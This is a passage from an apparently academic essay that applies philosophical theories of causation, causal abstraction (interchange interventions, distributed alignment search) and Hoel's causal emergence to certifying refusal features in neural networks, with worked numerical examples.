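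McDonald's proposal deals with both of Franklin-Hall's examples, but its answer depends on which possibilities we consider. This is tolerable in a safety case, whose scope must already state the conditions it covers. It becomes a problem if the tests cover a narrower range than the scope does. If a benchmark contrasts a few stock harmful prompts with a few stock harmless ones, refusals may correlate as closely with the prompts' wording as with their harmfulness. The benchmark is then limited in the same way as the paint factory with its two colours, while users can send prompts unlike any it contains.

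### Rocks, poisons and backups

*Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* (McDonnell, 2017) sets out awkward consequences of the claim that a disproportionate cause is not a cause. Socrates drank hemlock and died, but other poisons would also have killed him, so the claim implies that poison caused his death and hemlock did not. It also implies that Suzy's rock doesn't cause the window to break if a brick would have broken it too. McDonald replies that when we say hemlock killed Socrates, we take the alternative to be that he drank no poison, which makes hemlock proportional. McDonnell finds it implausible that our judgements depend on the alternatives, since people agree about these examples without being told what the alternatives were.

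McDonnell's more serious objection concerns backups. Suzy throws the only rock and breaks the window. If she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have thrown it and broken the window. Suzy's throw therefore fails List and Menzies's absence condition, but "a child's throw" passes, because the window wouldn't have broken if neither child had thrown. Yet nearly everyone who writes about causation agrees that Suzy's throw broke the window. Woodward gets this answer by holding fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw, so that the window breaks only if Suzy throws.

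The objection matters for AI because developers install backups on purpose. Suppose an external filter blocks any dangerous answer that the model fails to refuse. On List and Menzies's conditions, the model's refusal feature then isn't what causes a user not to get a nerve agent recipe, because the filter would have withheld it anyway. The model may also have internal backups. Researchers have found several refusal components in the same model, so switching off one may change nothing because another takes over. An engineer who concluded that the first component was idle would be repeating the mistake from the Suzy example. Woodward's procedure is better, since it keeps the backup inactive, as it actually was, and then switches off the component.

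McDonnell concludes that proportionality is a mark of good explanations rather than a condition for causation, and that it therefore can't answer Kim. But Woodward's answer to Kim doesn't depend on proportionality. If intervening on the feature and intervening on the activations can each change the outcome, both are causes and the exclusion principle is false. This position is easier to defend than List and Menzies's, and it is enough for a safety case. A developer who relies on a refusal feature has to check whether the details it leaves out could change the result, but doesn't have to show that the activations are not causes.

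### What a certifier can use

Certifiers can use the theory to test whether low-level detail matters. They hold the high-level variable at one value, vary the low-level state that realises it, and check whether the outcome changes. If it never changes under the conditions the certificate covers, the safety case need not specify which low-level state the network is in. In the original network, a reviewer who knows that the strength is above 4 would learn nothing more about refusal from the two activations, but in the altered network the reviewer also needs to know whether the first activation exceeds 6.

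For safety, the presence condition matters more than the absence condition. If the presence condition fails, the network can give a dangerous answer even when the refusal feature is high. If only the absence condition fails, the network sometimes refuses when the feature is low, which may annoy users but doesn't help them do harm. Experiments that remove the refusal direction mainly test the absence condition, while experiments that add it and check whether the model then refuses test the presence condition. A safety case that relies on the feature should therefore prioritize the second kind, across as many different low-level states as possible.

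Passing the test on some realisers doesn't guarantee that the rest will pass. List and Menzies's conditions concern only the closest situations, and downwards exclusion requires the effect to persist under only some of the closest alternative realisers. In the altered network, "strength above 4" would still count as the cause of refusal if we treated activations of 7 and 1 as too remote to consider. Random testing of high-feature states can put an upper bound on the rate of such exceptions, the same 3/n that applies to prompts, but people who write jailbreaks search for the exceptions, and may need only one.

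## When a high-level model exactly matches a network's causal structure

List and Menzies's conditions deal with one cause and one effect at a time. But a developer who says that a network classifies a request and then refuses it is proposing a causal model with several variables and a rule for each. The theory of causal abstraction gives conditions under which such a causal model is faithful to the network.

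A high-level model matches a network exactly if two ways of predicting an intervention's effect always give the same answer. In the first, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into high-level terms. In the second, we translate the intervention into high-level terms and run the high-level model with it.

### The consistency equation

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this idea in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). They wanted to know when two causal models with different variables can both describe the same system, and they called the relation between them an exact transformation. Because their models involve chance, the definition requires that, after any intervention, the translated low-level variables have the same distribution as the high-level variables have after the translated intervention. They offered no criterion for choosing among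 the many exact transformations a system may have.

Beckers and Halpern found the definition of exact transformation too weak. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), they constructed two unrelated models that are exact transformations of each other. They then proposed stricter definitions. One requires that for every choice of probabilities in the low-level model, some choice of probabilities in the high-level model gives an exact transformation. The strictest, according to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), is constructive abstraction, which builds each high-level variable from its own group of low-level variables.

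The 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, adapts these definitions to neural networks. It leaves out probability, because a network's activations follow from its inputs and weights, and it allows a wider range of interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the central condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

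- L is the low-level model (the network) and H is the high-level model.
- i is an intervention on the network, and L_i is the network with that intervention in place. Giving the network an input counts as an intervention, because it sets the input variables.
- Run gives the values of all the variables in a model once it has run.
- τ (tau) translates a complete set of low-level values into high-level values.
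- ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the high-level model.

The equation must hold for every intervention that ω translates, which we call the listed interventions. Neither τ nor ω has to cover everything that could happen in the network, but τ must reach every state of the high-level model and ω must reach every intervention on it. If one listed intervention sets everything that another sets and more, the same must be true of their translations.

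Kim could accept the equation and still regard H as a summary of what L does, so the equation doesn't settle the exclusion argument. But it makes Baumgartner's problem about interventions easier to handle, because ω specifies which changes to the activations count as setting a high-level variable. Nobody has to change that variable while holding the activations fixed.

### A network that compares two pairs

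Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, either matching or not matching. The answer is yes for AABB, where both pairs match, and for ABCD, where neither does. It is no for AABC, where only the first pair matches. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not succeeded at it.

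The high-level model is a circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1. Its other variables follow three rules:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise
B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Its authors chose the weights by hand. The first hidden layer computes

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
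H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)
H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let a = H₁ + H₂ and b = H₃ + H₄. On any ordinary run, at most one unit in each pair is positive, so a is the absolute difference between the first two inputs and b is the absolute difference between the last two. The second hidden layer computes

K₁ = max(0, a − b)
K₂ = max(0, b − a)
K₃ = a
K₄ = b

The output adds K₁ and K₂ and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, again replacing any negative result with 0:

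Y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of 0 means "alike" and a positive output means "not alike". With inputs of 0 and 1, only four cases can arise.

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Sum before the cut-off at 0 | Y | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Alike |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not alike |
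| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Alike |

The minus signs on the last two weights are essential, although at least one copy of the paper lacks them. If the weights were +0.99, two different pairs would give an output of 1.98, and the network would wrongly classify them as "not alike". The minus signs appear in the corresponding formula in *Causal Abstraction* and in the working code of a companion notebook by Geiger, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, which uses weights of −0.999999.

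To compare the circuit with the network, we need an alignment map, which assigns parts of the network to each high-level variable and translates their values. Here each A corresponds to one input. B₁ corresponds to H₁ and H₂, and is 1 when they are equal. B₂ corresponds to H₃ and H₄ in the same way. C corresponds to Y, and is 1 when Y is 0. The units K₁ to K₄ correspond to nothing in the circuit.

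A high-level model is a constructive abstraction of a network if it satisfies the consistency equation under a map of this kind. Geiger and colleagues show that every such map combines three operations. The first drops some variables, here K₁ to K₄. The second merges groups of variables, here H₁ and H₂. The third, coarse-graining, merges values. For B₁, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different", so the circuit no longer records which input was larger.

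### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's activity on one input, the base, with the activity it would have on another input, the source. Suppose the base is (0, 0, 1, 0). The values in its first pair match and those in its second pair differ, so the network answers "not alike". The source is (1, 0, 0, 0), where the values in the first pair differ. On the source, H₁ is 1 and H₂ is 0, and we copy these two values into the run on the base.

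Now a and b are both 1, so Y = 0 and the network outputs "alike". In the circuit, the same intervention sets B₁ to 0 while A₃ and A₄ keep B₂ at 0. The two are equal, so C = 1, which also means "alike". The translated values of the other variables agree too, so the consistency equation holds for this intervention.

We can check all the others at once. For any 0/1 input, each pair of hidden units ends up as (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). An experimenter can leave each pair alone or set it to one of those three states, which gives 16 combinations for each of the 16 inputs, or 256 runs. In every run, a and b are each 0 or 1, and the table shows that the network then gives the same answer as the circuit, so the match is exact.

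Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts. It is 100% when the high-level model exactly matches the network's causal structure. Swapping in activity from the same input changes nothing, so IIA restricted to such swaps is ordinary accuracy. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA is in one respect a weaker test than the consistency equation, because it compares only the outputs and ignores the high-level model's other variables.

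Interchange interventions can show that a high-level model is wrong even when its output is correct for every input. For the network that returns the larger of two numbers, the earlier yes/no model satisfies the consistency equation if the list contains only inputs. It fails if the list also includes replacing the values of Y₁ and Y₂ on input (3, 5) with their values from (5, 3).

### Where the match ends

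The circuit's inputs can only be 0 or 1, but the network accepts any numbers. Suppose we let the circuit accept any numbers too, and have it check whether the two numbers in each pair are exactly equal. The network still answers correctly when the numbers are equal in both pairs, since a and b are then 0. It is also correct when they are equal in only one pair. If a = 0, for example, then Y = 0.01b, which is positive.

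It can go wrong when both pairs are different. If b is larger than a, the sum before the cut-off is

(b − a) − 0.99(a + b) = 0.01b − 1.99a

Y is positive when b is more than 199 times a. For example, the input (0, 1, 0, 200) gives a = 1 and b = 200, so Y = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. The two numbers in each pair differ, so the circuit outputs "alike", but the network outputs "not alike". The same happens if a is more than 199 times b.

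If we draw all four inputs at random between 0 and 1, this error occurs about once in 150 trials, so modest testing would reveal it. With the notebook's weights of −0.999999, the error requires one difference to be nearly two million times the other, and it occurs only about once in 1.5 million trials. A tester who ran 100,000 random inputs would probably see no failures, but anyone who knew the formula could write down a failing input immediately. Moving the weights closer to −1 makes errors rarer, but at exactly −1 the network can no longer detect that one pair is the same and the other different, because Y is always 0.

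The match can also break on 0/1 inputs if we put the hidden units into a state that no input produces. Suppose we set H₁ and H₂ both to 5. The alignment map translates them as "same" because they are equal, but the network adds them and gets a = 10. If the second pair is the same, the network computes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 and outputs "not alike", while the circuit predicts "alike". If the second pair is different, b = 1 and the sum before the cut-off is 9 − 10.89 = −1.89, so the network outputs "alike", while the circuit predicts "not alike".

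The map could be wrong. If it translated a pair of hidden units as "same" only when both are 0, it would translate (5, 5) as "different", and the circuit would then predict both answers correctly. The two maps agree on every state that a 0/1 input produces, so we couldn't choose between them from ordinary runs. But the second map also fails if we set H₁ to 500 and H₂ to 0. The network then answers "not alike" whether the second pair is the same (b = 0) or different (b = 1). Neither value of B₁ predicts both answers, so no yes/no translation of this state can work.

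The theory leaves such states out. Geiger and colleagues let an alignment map leave some states untranslated, whereas Beckers and Halpern required it to cover all of them. When researchers rely on interchange interventions, the map covers only states that some input produces. The states (5, 5) and (500, 0) are then not counterexamples, because ω doesn't translate interventions that create them. This is a reasonable way to define a match, but a claim that a model "exactly matches" a network is incomplete without the list of interventions.

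### Why trained networks need a rotation

The pair-comparison network is easy to interpret because its designers gave each high-level variable its own units. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts all the weights together to improve the output, whether or not the variables end up in separate units. The resulting network typically spreads each variable over many units, and each unit carries parts of several variables. Swapping whole units therefore transfers parts of several variables at once.

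Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem in a network with two hidden units. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and is supposed to answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is positive. This value is about 0.08 for (1, 1) and negative for the other three inputs, so the network is correct on all four.

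Suppose we match H₁ to a high-level variable that holds the first input, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the high-level model, copying the first input from the source makes both inputs 1, so the output is "true". In the network, copying H₁ from the source sets it to 0.60, while H₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. Their sum is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false".

Of the 16 combinations of base and source, only this one fails, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 94%. The match becomes exact if we first rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees. The new coordinates are x₁ and x₂, and swapping the first one always has the effect that the high-level model predicts.

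Rotating the coordinates is an example of a translation, which re-describes a model in new variables whose states correspond one-to-one with the old ones. Geiger and colleagues prove that a translation is always an exact transformation. However, it changes which operations count as setting a single variable. To set one rotated coordinate, an engineer usually has to change several activations together, by amounts that depend on their current values.

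Nobody knows the right rotation of a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds one by trial and correction:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations in one layer.
2. Rotate both sets of activations with the current rotation matrix.
3. Replace some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
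4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run.
5. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error.

The network's weights stay fixed. The experimenter still has to propose the high-level model, choose which layer to search, and decide how many coordinates to give each variable.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a network they had trained on the pair-comparison task, with each object represented by a list of random numbers. With 16 units in each layer, the method found a rotation of the first hidden layer that gave an IIA of 100% for a model with both equality variables. Without rotation, a brute-force search for groups of units that matched those variables reached only 60%, and even the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one reached only 73%. In the third hidden layer, the method did no better than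 chance, about 50%, so anyone claiming that the network computes the two equalities has to specify the layer. These figures are the best of three runs on the same interventions that the method used to fit the rotation, so they don't show how well the match would hold on new interventions.

A second experiment shows that even an IIA of 100% does not establish what a variable contains. The researchers used a version of BERT, an early language model, that could tell whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. The search found a perfect match for a yes/no variable recording whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation could separate out a part that identified one of the words, with an IIA of up to 98%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that the network stores the two words rather than the relation between them. On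 the pair-comparison task, the same test gave an IIA near 50%, which suggests that the network there does store whether the first pair is equal.

Researchers continue to use the method on larger models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how a Llama model reasons about concepts that repeat in a cycle. But rotations won't always be enough. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks store sequences in a layered form that no rotation can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard cited this finding in 2025, but knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

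### No computation without abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard use translation and constructive abstraction to say what it takes for a system to carry out a computation. Under their principle of "no computation without abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. This means there must be some way to re-describe the system and then group its variables so that the consistency equation holds. The principle's name is adapted from Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation".

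The principle allows some odd translations. In the paper that proposes it, a second circuit for the pair-comparison task has middle variables D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first pair is the same, and D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, so changing D₁ has no effect on the output. We can still recover the original variables, because B₁ equals D₁, and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. The second circuit therefore translates into the first, even though B₁ does affect the output there.

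The match depends on what counts as setting B₁. To set it to 1 in the second circuit, an engineer must fix D₁ at 1 and also rewire D₂ so that it checks only whether the second pair is the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people would deny that the second circuit really implements the first algorithm. They present their principle as a necessary condition, and are inclined to think it is also sufficient if the aim is only to explain a fixed, well-defined behaviour. They think that predicting behaviour on new inputs requires tighter limits on translation, perhaps allowing only rotations and other linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, without any limits, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task.

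The difference between the two circuits matters for a safety case because a safeguard has to act on the system as it is. A monitor could read B₁ from either circuit, but a safeguard that overwrote D₁ would do nothing, and the version that does work replaces part of the circuit. A developer who claims an exact match should therefore specify the operations behind ω as well as the high-level model.

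### What an exact match gives a certifier

If the match is exact, a reviewer can correctly answer any question about a listed intervention using only the high-level model. For the pair-comparison network on 0/1 inputs, the reviewer can reason about three simple rules instead of 36 weights. These rules predict what the network would do on a given input, which is all a behavioural test covers, and also what it would have done if its comparison of the first pair had come out differently.

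Suppose a network exactly matched the high-level model "classify the request, then refuse if it is dangerous" on every input in a safety case's scope, and on every swap of its internal classification between those inputs. A reviewer could then conclude that the network refuses every dangerous request in scope. The reviewer could also conclude that copying the classification from any dangerous request into a harmless one would produce a refusal. This is the presence condition from List and Menzies, extended from the closest situations to all of these inputs and swaps.

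Establishing such a match takes more than a high IIA. In his notebook, Geiger tests a hand-built network on 2,048 sampled interchange interventions, and it gives the predicted output every time. By the 3/n rule, this alone would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.15% of interventions sampled the same way fail. The exact result for the four-input network is stronger because we checked every case. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) also completely checks networks that process images of digits and pass the results through a few yes/no units. Accuracy on new images of the same kind could not show what information a network was using. In one set of networks, the intended high-level model mispredicted 52% of interventions on at most two variables.

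Large language models have far too many inputs and activations for a complete check, so one option is to narrow the claim to some of the inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's inputs into those where a proposed high-level model predicts the effects of interchange interventions well and those where it doesn't. We derived the exact boundary algebraically for the pair-comparison network on real inputs. A developer who can only estimate the boundary from samples has weaker grounds for saying that users will stay inside it.

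An exact match also doesn't cover interventions that are not on the list, even small ones. Take the pair-comparison network on an input where both pairs are different, so that K₁ is 0 and the network correctly answers "alike". If a fault or an engineer's edit sets K₁ to 2, the output becomes 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the answer changes to "not alike". The circuit cannot predict this change because it has no variable for K₁. If the developer expects to edit activations, the safety case has to cover those edits separately. The same applies to compression and further training, which change the weights and so produce a different low-level model.

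The list also depends on human judgement. Translating the inputs is trivial in the pair-comparison network, since 0 means 0 and 1 means 1. But for a refusal model, whoever defines requests of kind X may mislabel a disguised request as harmless. The high-level model will then predict that the network answers that request, and a network that does answer it will match the model perfectly.

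## The view that coarser descriptions can be causally stronger

An exact match shows that a high-level model predicts what a network will do under the listed interventions, but not that it describes the network's causal structure better than the activations and weights do. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that a coarser description can be better in this sense, and that we can measure by how much. In 2013 he, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed scoring each description of a system by the strength of the causal relations between its states. They found systems whose coarse descriptions score higher than the detailed ones, and called this causal emergence. If it occurs in neural networks, a reviewer might have a reason besides readability to prefer features or algorithm steps to weights.

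### Effective information

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, treats a system as a table that gives, for each present state, the probability of each next state. To measure how much the present state matters, we set it to each of its n possible values equally often and ask how much the next state reveals about our choice. The answer, in bits, is the effective information (EI). If C is the state we set and E is the state that follows,

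EI = H(E) − H(E|C)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and log₂ k when k outcomes are equally likely. H(E) is our uncertainty about the next state before we know which state was set, and H(E|C) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know.

Two things can make EI low: noise, and different states leading to the same result. Hoel measures them separately:

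determinism = 1 − H(E|C) / log₂ n
degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n
EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

Determinism is 1 when every state has a single certain successor, and 0 when every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Degeneracy is 0 when the next states are evenly spread, and 1 when all states lead to the same state.

Hoel's simplest example has eight states. The system moves at random among the first seven, each with probability 1/7, and stays in the eighth if it starts there. If all eight starting states are equally likely, so are all eight next states, so H(E) is 3 bits and degeneracy is 0. But seven of the eight starting states leave log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty about the next state. H(E|C) is therefore 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, which gives an EI of 0.54 bits and a determinism of only 0.18.

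Grouping the seven noisy states into one gives a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. If we set the system to each state half the time, H(E) is 1 bit, H(E|C) is 0, and EI is 1 bit. By this measure, the coarse description is causally stronger than the detailed one by 0.46 bits.

Hoel compares such grouping to an error-correcting code, which makes communication over a noisy line reliable by using only some of the signals the line can carry. In his example, three states move at random among themselves and a fourth stays put. A sender who uses all four as separate signals puts 2 bits into each step, but only 0.81 bits get through on average. If the sender treats the three random states as one signal and the fourth as another, each step carries 1 bit and all of it gets through. A 12-bit message then takes 12 steps instead of 6, but it arrives without errors. According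 to Hoel, high-level causes are reliable in the same way because many low-level states realise each one, so noise that only swaps one of those states for another leaves the high-level cause unchanged.

### The same gain without noise

A neural network's forward pass, the computation that takes it from an input to its output scores, has no such noise, apart from small rounding differences between chips. But it may have plenty of degeneracy, since many different prompts end in a refusal. Hoel shows that removing degeneracy can raise EI too. In a network of six AND gates, each of which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, determinism is already 1 but degeneracy is 0.59. Grouping the gates removes the degeneracy and raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits.

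A smaller case makes it easier to see where the gain comes from. Suppose that states A, B and C all lead to A, and D stays at D. If we set each of the four states equally often, the next state is A three times out of four and D otherwise. There is no noise, so

EI = ¾ × log₂(4/3) + ¼ × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits

If we group A, B and C and set each of the two resulting states half the time, EI rises to 1 bit.

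But we have also changed how often we set D, from a quarter of the time to half. If we keep the original weights, ¾ for the group and ¼ for D, EI is 0.81 bits again, so the whole gain comes from weighting the interventions differently. The same is true of the eight-state chain, where the grouped description with weights of 7/8 and 1/8 has an EI of 0.54 bits, exactly as before.

### Whether the weights may change

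In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this criticism with an eight-state version of the deterministic case. Anyone who knows the low-level state can work out which group it belongs to, so the low-level state must predict the future at least as well as the group. The grouped description scores higher only because Hoel uses equal weights at both levels, even though equal weights for the low-level states imply unequal weights for the groups. Aaronson accepts high-level causal explanations, such as that he scratched his nose because it itched, but he doesn't think they raise any difficulty for reductionists.

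In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) replies that inherited weights lead to absurd results. For example, to measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we would have to weight the switch's positions by the atoms that make them up. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) liken using equal weights to running a separate randomised trial at each level.

This is a good defence of equal weights within any one experiment. A trial that gives a drug to half its patients can measure the drug's effect well, even if hardly anyone outside the trial takes it. It is a weaker defence of comparing levels, because two trials with different mixtures of interventions can give different numbers of bits for the same mechanism. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), by Comolatti and Hoel, finds high-level gains for every measure of causation it examines. The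 only combination of measure and weighting without a gain is EI weighted by how often the system actually visits each state, which is close to what Aaronson wants.

Hoel also suggested in 2016 that the mixture that favours the high level might sometimes occur in nature. Aaronson answers that many other mixtures might occur just as well. For a deployed AI model, the mixture depends on users' prompts, and there is no reason to expect equal weights at either level. A developer who wanted to use EI in a safety case would have to justify the mixture's weights separately.

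### Groups whose members behave differently

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, raise two further objections to how Hoel defines an intervention on a group, which is to set each of its members equally often and average the results. If the members have different effects, "set the system to this group" is ambiguous. For example, total cholesterol combines HDL and LDL, so raising the total by 10 points may help or harm the heart, depending on which of the two goes up.

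A small system with 16 states shows how this affects EI. The first 14 states lead to state 1, state 15 leads to state 16, and state 16 stays put. We group the first 15 and leave state 16 on its own. With equal weights at each level, EI rises from 0.54 to 0.82 bits, so the grouped description counts as causally stronger. That description gives the system a 1/15 probability of leaving the group, but this is not the probability for any state in the group, since the system never leaves from 14 of them and always leaves from the other.

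One of the journal's referees doubted that ambiguity was such a problem for Hoel. The referee argued that combining states with opposing effects should lower causal strength, so a search for the strongest description would exclude the combination. This is partly right, because moving state 15 into the other group raises EI to a full 1 bit, and an exhaustive search would therefore select that grouping. But the ambiguous grouping still scores well above the low-level description, so showing that a grouping scores higher than the low level doesn't rule out exceptions within the grouping.

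Eberhardt and Lee's other objection is that marginalising (skipping over intermediate time steps) and abstracting (grouping states) do not commute. Suppose we want to know how likely the 16-state system is to have left the large group after two steps. If we group first and then run the grouped model twice, we get 1 − (14/15)², or about 13%. If we run the detailed model twice and then group, we get the correct answer, 1/15 or about 7%, because any run that hasn't left after one step is in state 1 and will stay there.

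The 2025 version of Hoel's theory has a check that deals with both problems. It runs the system for five steps from every low-level state and discards any grouping whose predictions differ at all from the low-level ones. The ambiguous grouping above would fail. Jansma and Hoel later dropped the check, saying it made no significant difference to their results, but they don't show the data. Dropping it may be reasonable in a study of how emergence is distributed over a system, but the reviewer of a safety case may be looking for a single exceptional state.

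Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, use a different grouping rule, taken from Chalupka and colleagues. They first choose the effect of interest, then group low-level states together if and only if those states give the effect the same probabilities. If the effect is whether the system ends up in state 16, the rule groups state 15 with state 16. This is a version of proportionality, and it suits certification better than a search for high EI because a safety case already has to specify which effect matters.

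### Causal power or a better description

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, questions whether a rise in EI has anything to do with causal power. EI measures how reliably we can predict the result of an arbitrary intervention. Every intervention on a high-level state is also an intervention on the low-level state beneath it, so any extra causal power at the high level should come with some change at the low level. But grouping the states changes only our description. Dewhurst concludes that the emergence is epistemic, meaning it improves our explanations and predictions without adding causal powers to the world. The patterns can still be objective, because it is a matter of fact which descriptions encode a system's regularities efficiently.

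Hoel's 2025 paper doesn't answer Dewhurst by name, but it takes a position on the same point. Hoel accepts that high-level states can be fully reducible to low-level ones, but holds that the gain in causal strength is not, because it consists in lower uncertainty about what causes what, and the uncertainty is lower only at the high level. Dewhurst could accept all of this and object only to the word "causal". A certifier doesn't need to settle that disagreement, because a safety case needs reliable predictions and could use them on either reading.

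### Causal Emergence 2.0

In his essay *Now published*, Hoel concedes that the mathematics of the first theory had holes and flaws, and that some people rejected it because of EI in particular. Causal Emergence 2.0 starts from two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given that cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when some other state occurs instead. Determinism and 1 − degeneracy are their counterparts in information theory, and they give the score

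score = determinism − degeneracy = EI / log₂ n

This score always lies between 0 and 1. The next step is to merge a few states at a time, moving from the most detailed description to coarser ones. Each new description's contribution is whatever it adds to the score. In Hoel's main example, four of eight states have identical transition probabilities. The detailed description scores 0.66, and the score rises to 1 as those four states are merged. Further merging adds nothing. The detailed description therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total, and the coarser descriptions together account for the rest.

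Even an eight-state system has 4,140 possible groupings, and a single path leaves out most of them. Jansma and Hoel therefore compare each grouping with every finer one that leads to it, and credit it only with its gain over the best of them. Usually only a few groupings contribute anything. Jansma and Hoel also construct small systems in which only one coarse description contributes, out of 877 possible descriptions.

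The new score behaves differently from EI in the four-state case, where A, B and C lead to A and D stays put.

| Description | Weights | EI (bits) | log₂ n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separately | ¼ each | 0.81 | 2 | 0.41 |
| A, B and C grouped | ¾ and ¼ | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| A, B and C grouped | ½ and ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hoel says that emergence in the new theory doesn't depend on equal weights, and the second row supports this. But EI is the same in the first two rows, and the score doubles because we divide EI by the logarithm of the number of states, which is 2 for four states and 1 for two. Equal weights then add the remaining 0.19.

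In one of Hoel's examples, the whole gain comes from the division. Eight states form two sets of four, and each state moves at random within its set. EI is 1 bit whether we describe the system by its eight states or its two sets, so there is no emergence under the first theory. The new score rises from 1/3 to 1 because we divide that 1 bit by 1 instead of 3. Hoel considers this an improvement, since the two sets are plainly the natural way to describe the system.

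He has a point, because a description that makes eight distinctions when only two affect the future is wasteful, and the score penalises that. The version based on sufficiency and necessity gives a similar result without logarithms. In the four-state case, A is not very necessary for what follows, since B or C would have had the same effect. Grouping the three states raises the score from 0.5 to 1 with either set of weights. This is close to List and Menzies's absence condition, which rules out causes that are too specific. So a higher score is evidence that the coarse description has dropped irrelevant detail, not that it contains more information about the future. By Aaronson's argument, it can't contain more once the weights are compatible.

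Hoel also thinks the new theory handles the exclusion argument better. In the first theory, the description with the highest EI excluded all the others, so even the low level could have no causal role, which Hoel came to find counterintuitive. In the new theory, each level contributes its share and none overrides the rest. Kim would probably object that the low-level state is still sufficient for everything that happens, so dividing a score among the levels doesn't show that they share the causal work.

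Hoel admits that emergence disappears if the low level is deterministic and one-to-one, so that every state has a certain successor and no two states share one. The low-level score is then already 1. He considers this condition rare in scientific models, which usually describe systems exposed to outside noise. Neural networks support his argument less well than most scientific models do, because their forward passes are deterministic. According to *Consilience in Causation*, in deterministic systems the low-level descriptions mostly have the stronger causal relations. Any emergence in a forward pass would have to come from degeneracy, where several states share a successor, as it does in the AND gates.

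### Whether the high level runs on its own

In *Software in the natural world* (2024), Rosas and colleagues instead ask whether a high-level description is causally closed, meaning complete enough to predict its own future. Hoel says we can think of such a description as its own cause. Software is the natural example, because a programmer can work out what a program will do next without looking at the circuits. Hoel objects that closure only identifies valid summaries of the low level and doesn't measure what they add. When every state in his eight-state example leads only to itself, the two-group description is consistent with the low level but adds nothing to the score.

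Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, treat the two questions separately. Their framework uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. They define emergence as an improvement in a chosen property after a permitted, nontrivial move to a coarser description. The property could be EI or, for example, the symmetry of a polygon. Closure is a separate requirement, which amounts to the consistency equation applied to change over time.

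When closure is only approximate, Liu and Zhang measure the largest disagreement between the high-level rule's predictions and the low-level system's behaviour over all the states under consideration. In the 16-state system, the largest disagreement is 14/15. It occurs at state 15, where the grouped model gives a 1/15 chance of leaving the group but the system is certain to leave. The same grouping raised EI from 0.54 to 0.82, so it clearly illustrates Liu and Zhang's warning that a better score can coexist with inaccurate high-level dynamics.

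Closure alone isn't enough either. Liu and Zhang note that a description with a single state covering everything the system could do passes any consistency test. It would be useless to a certifier because it doesn't distinguish refusing from complying.

### Language models and rare failures

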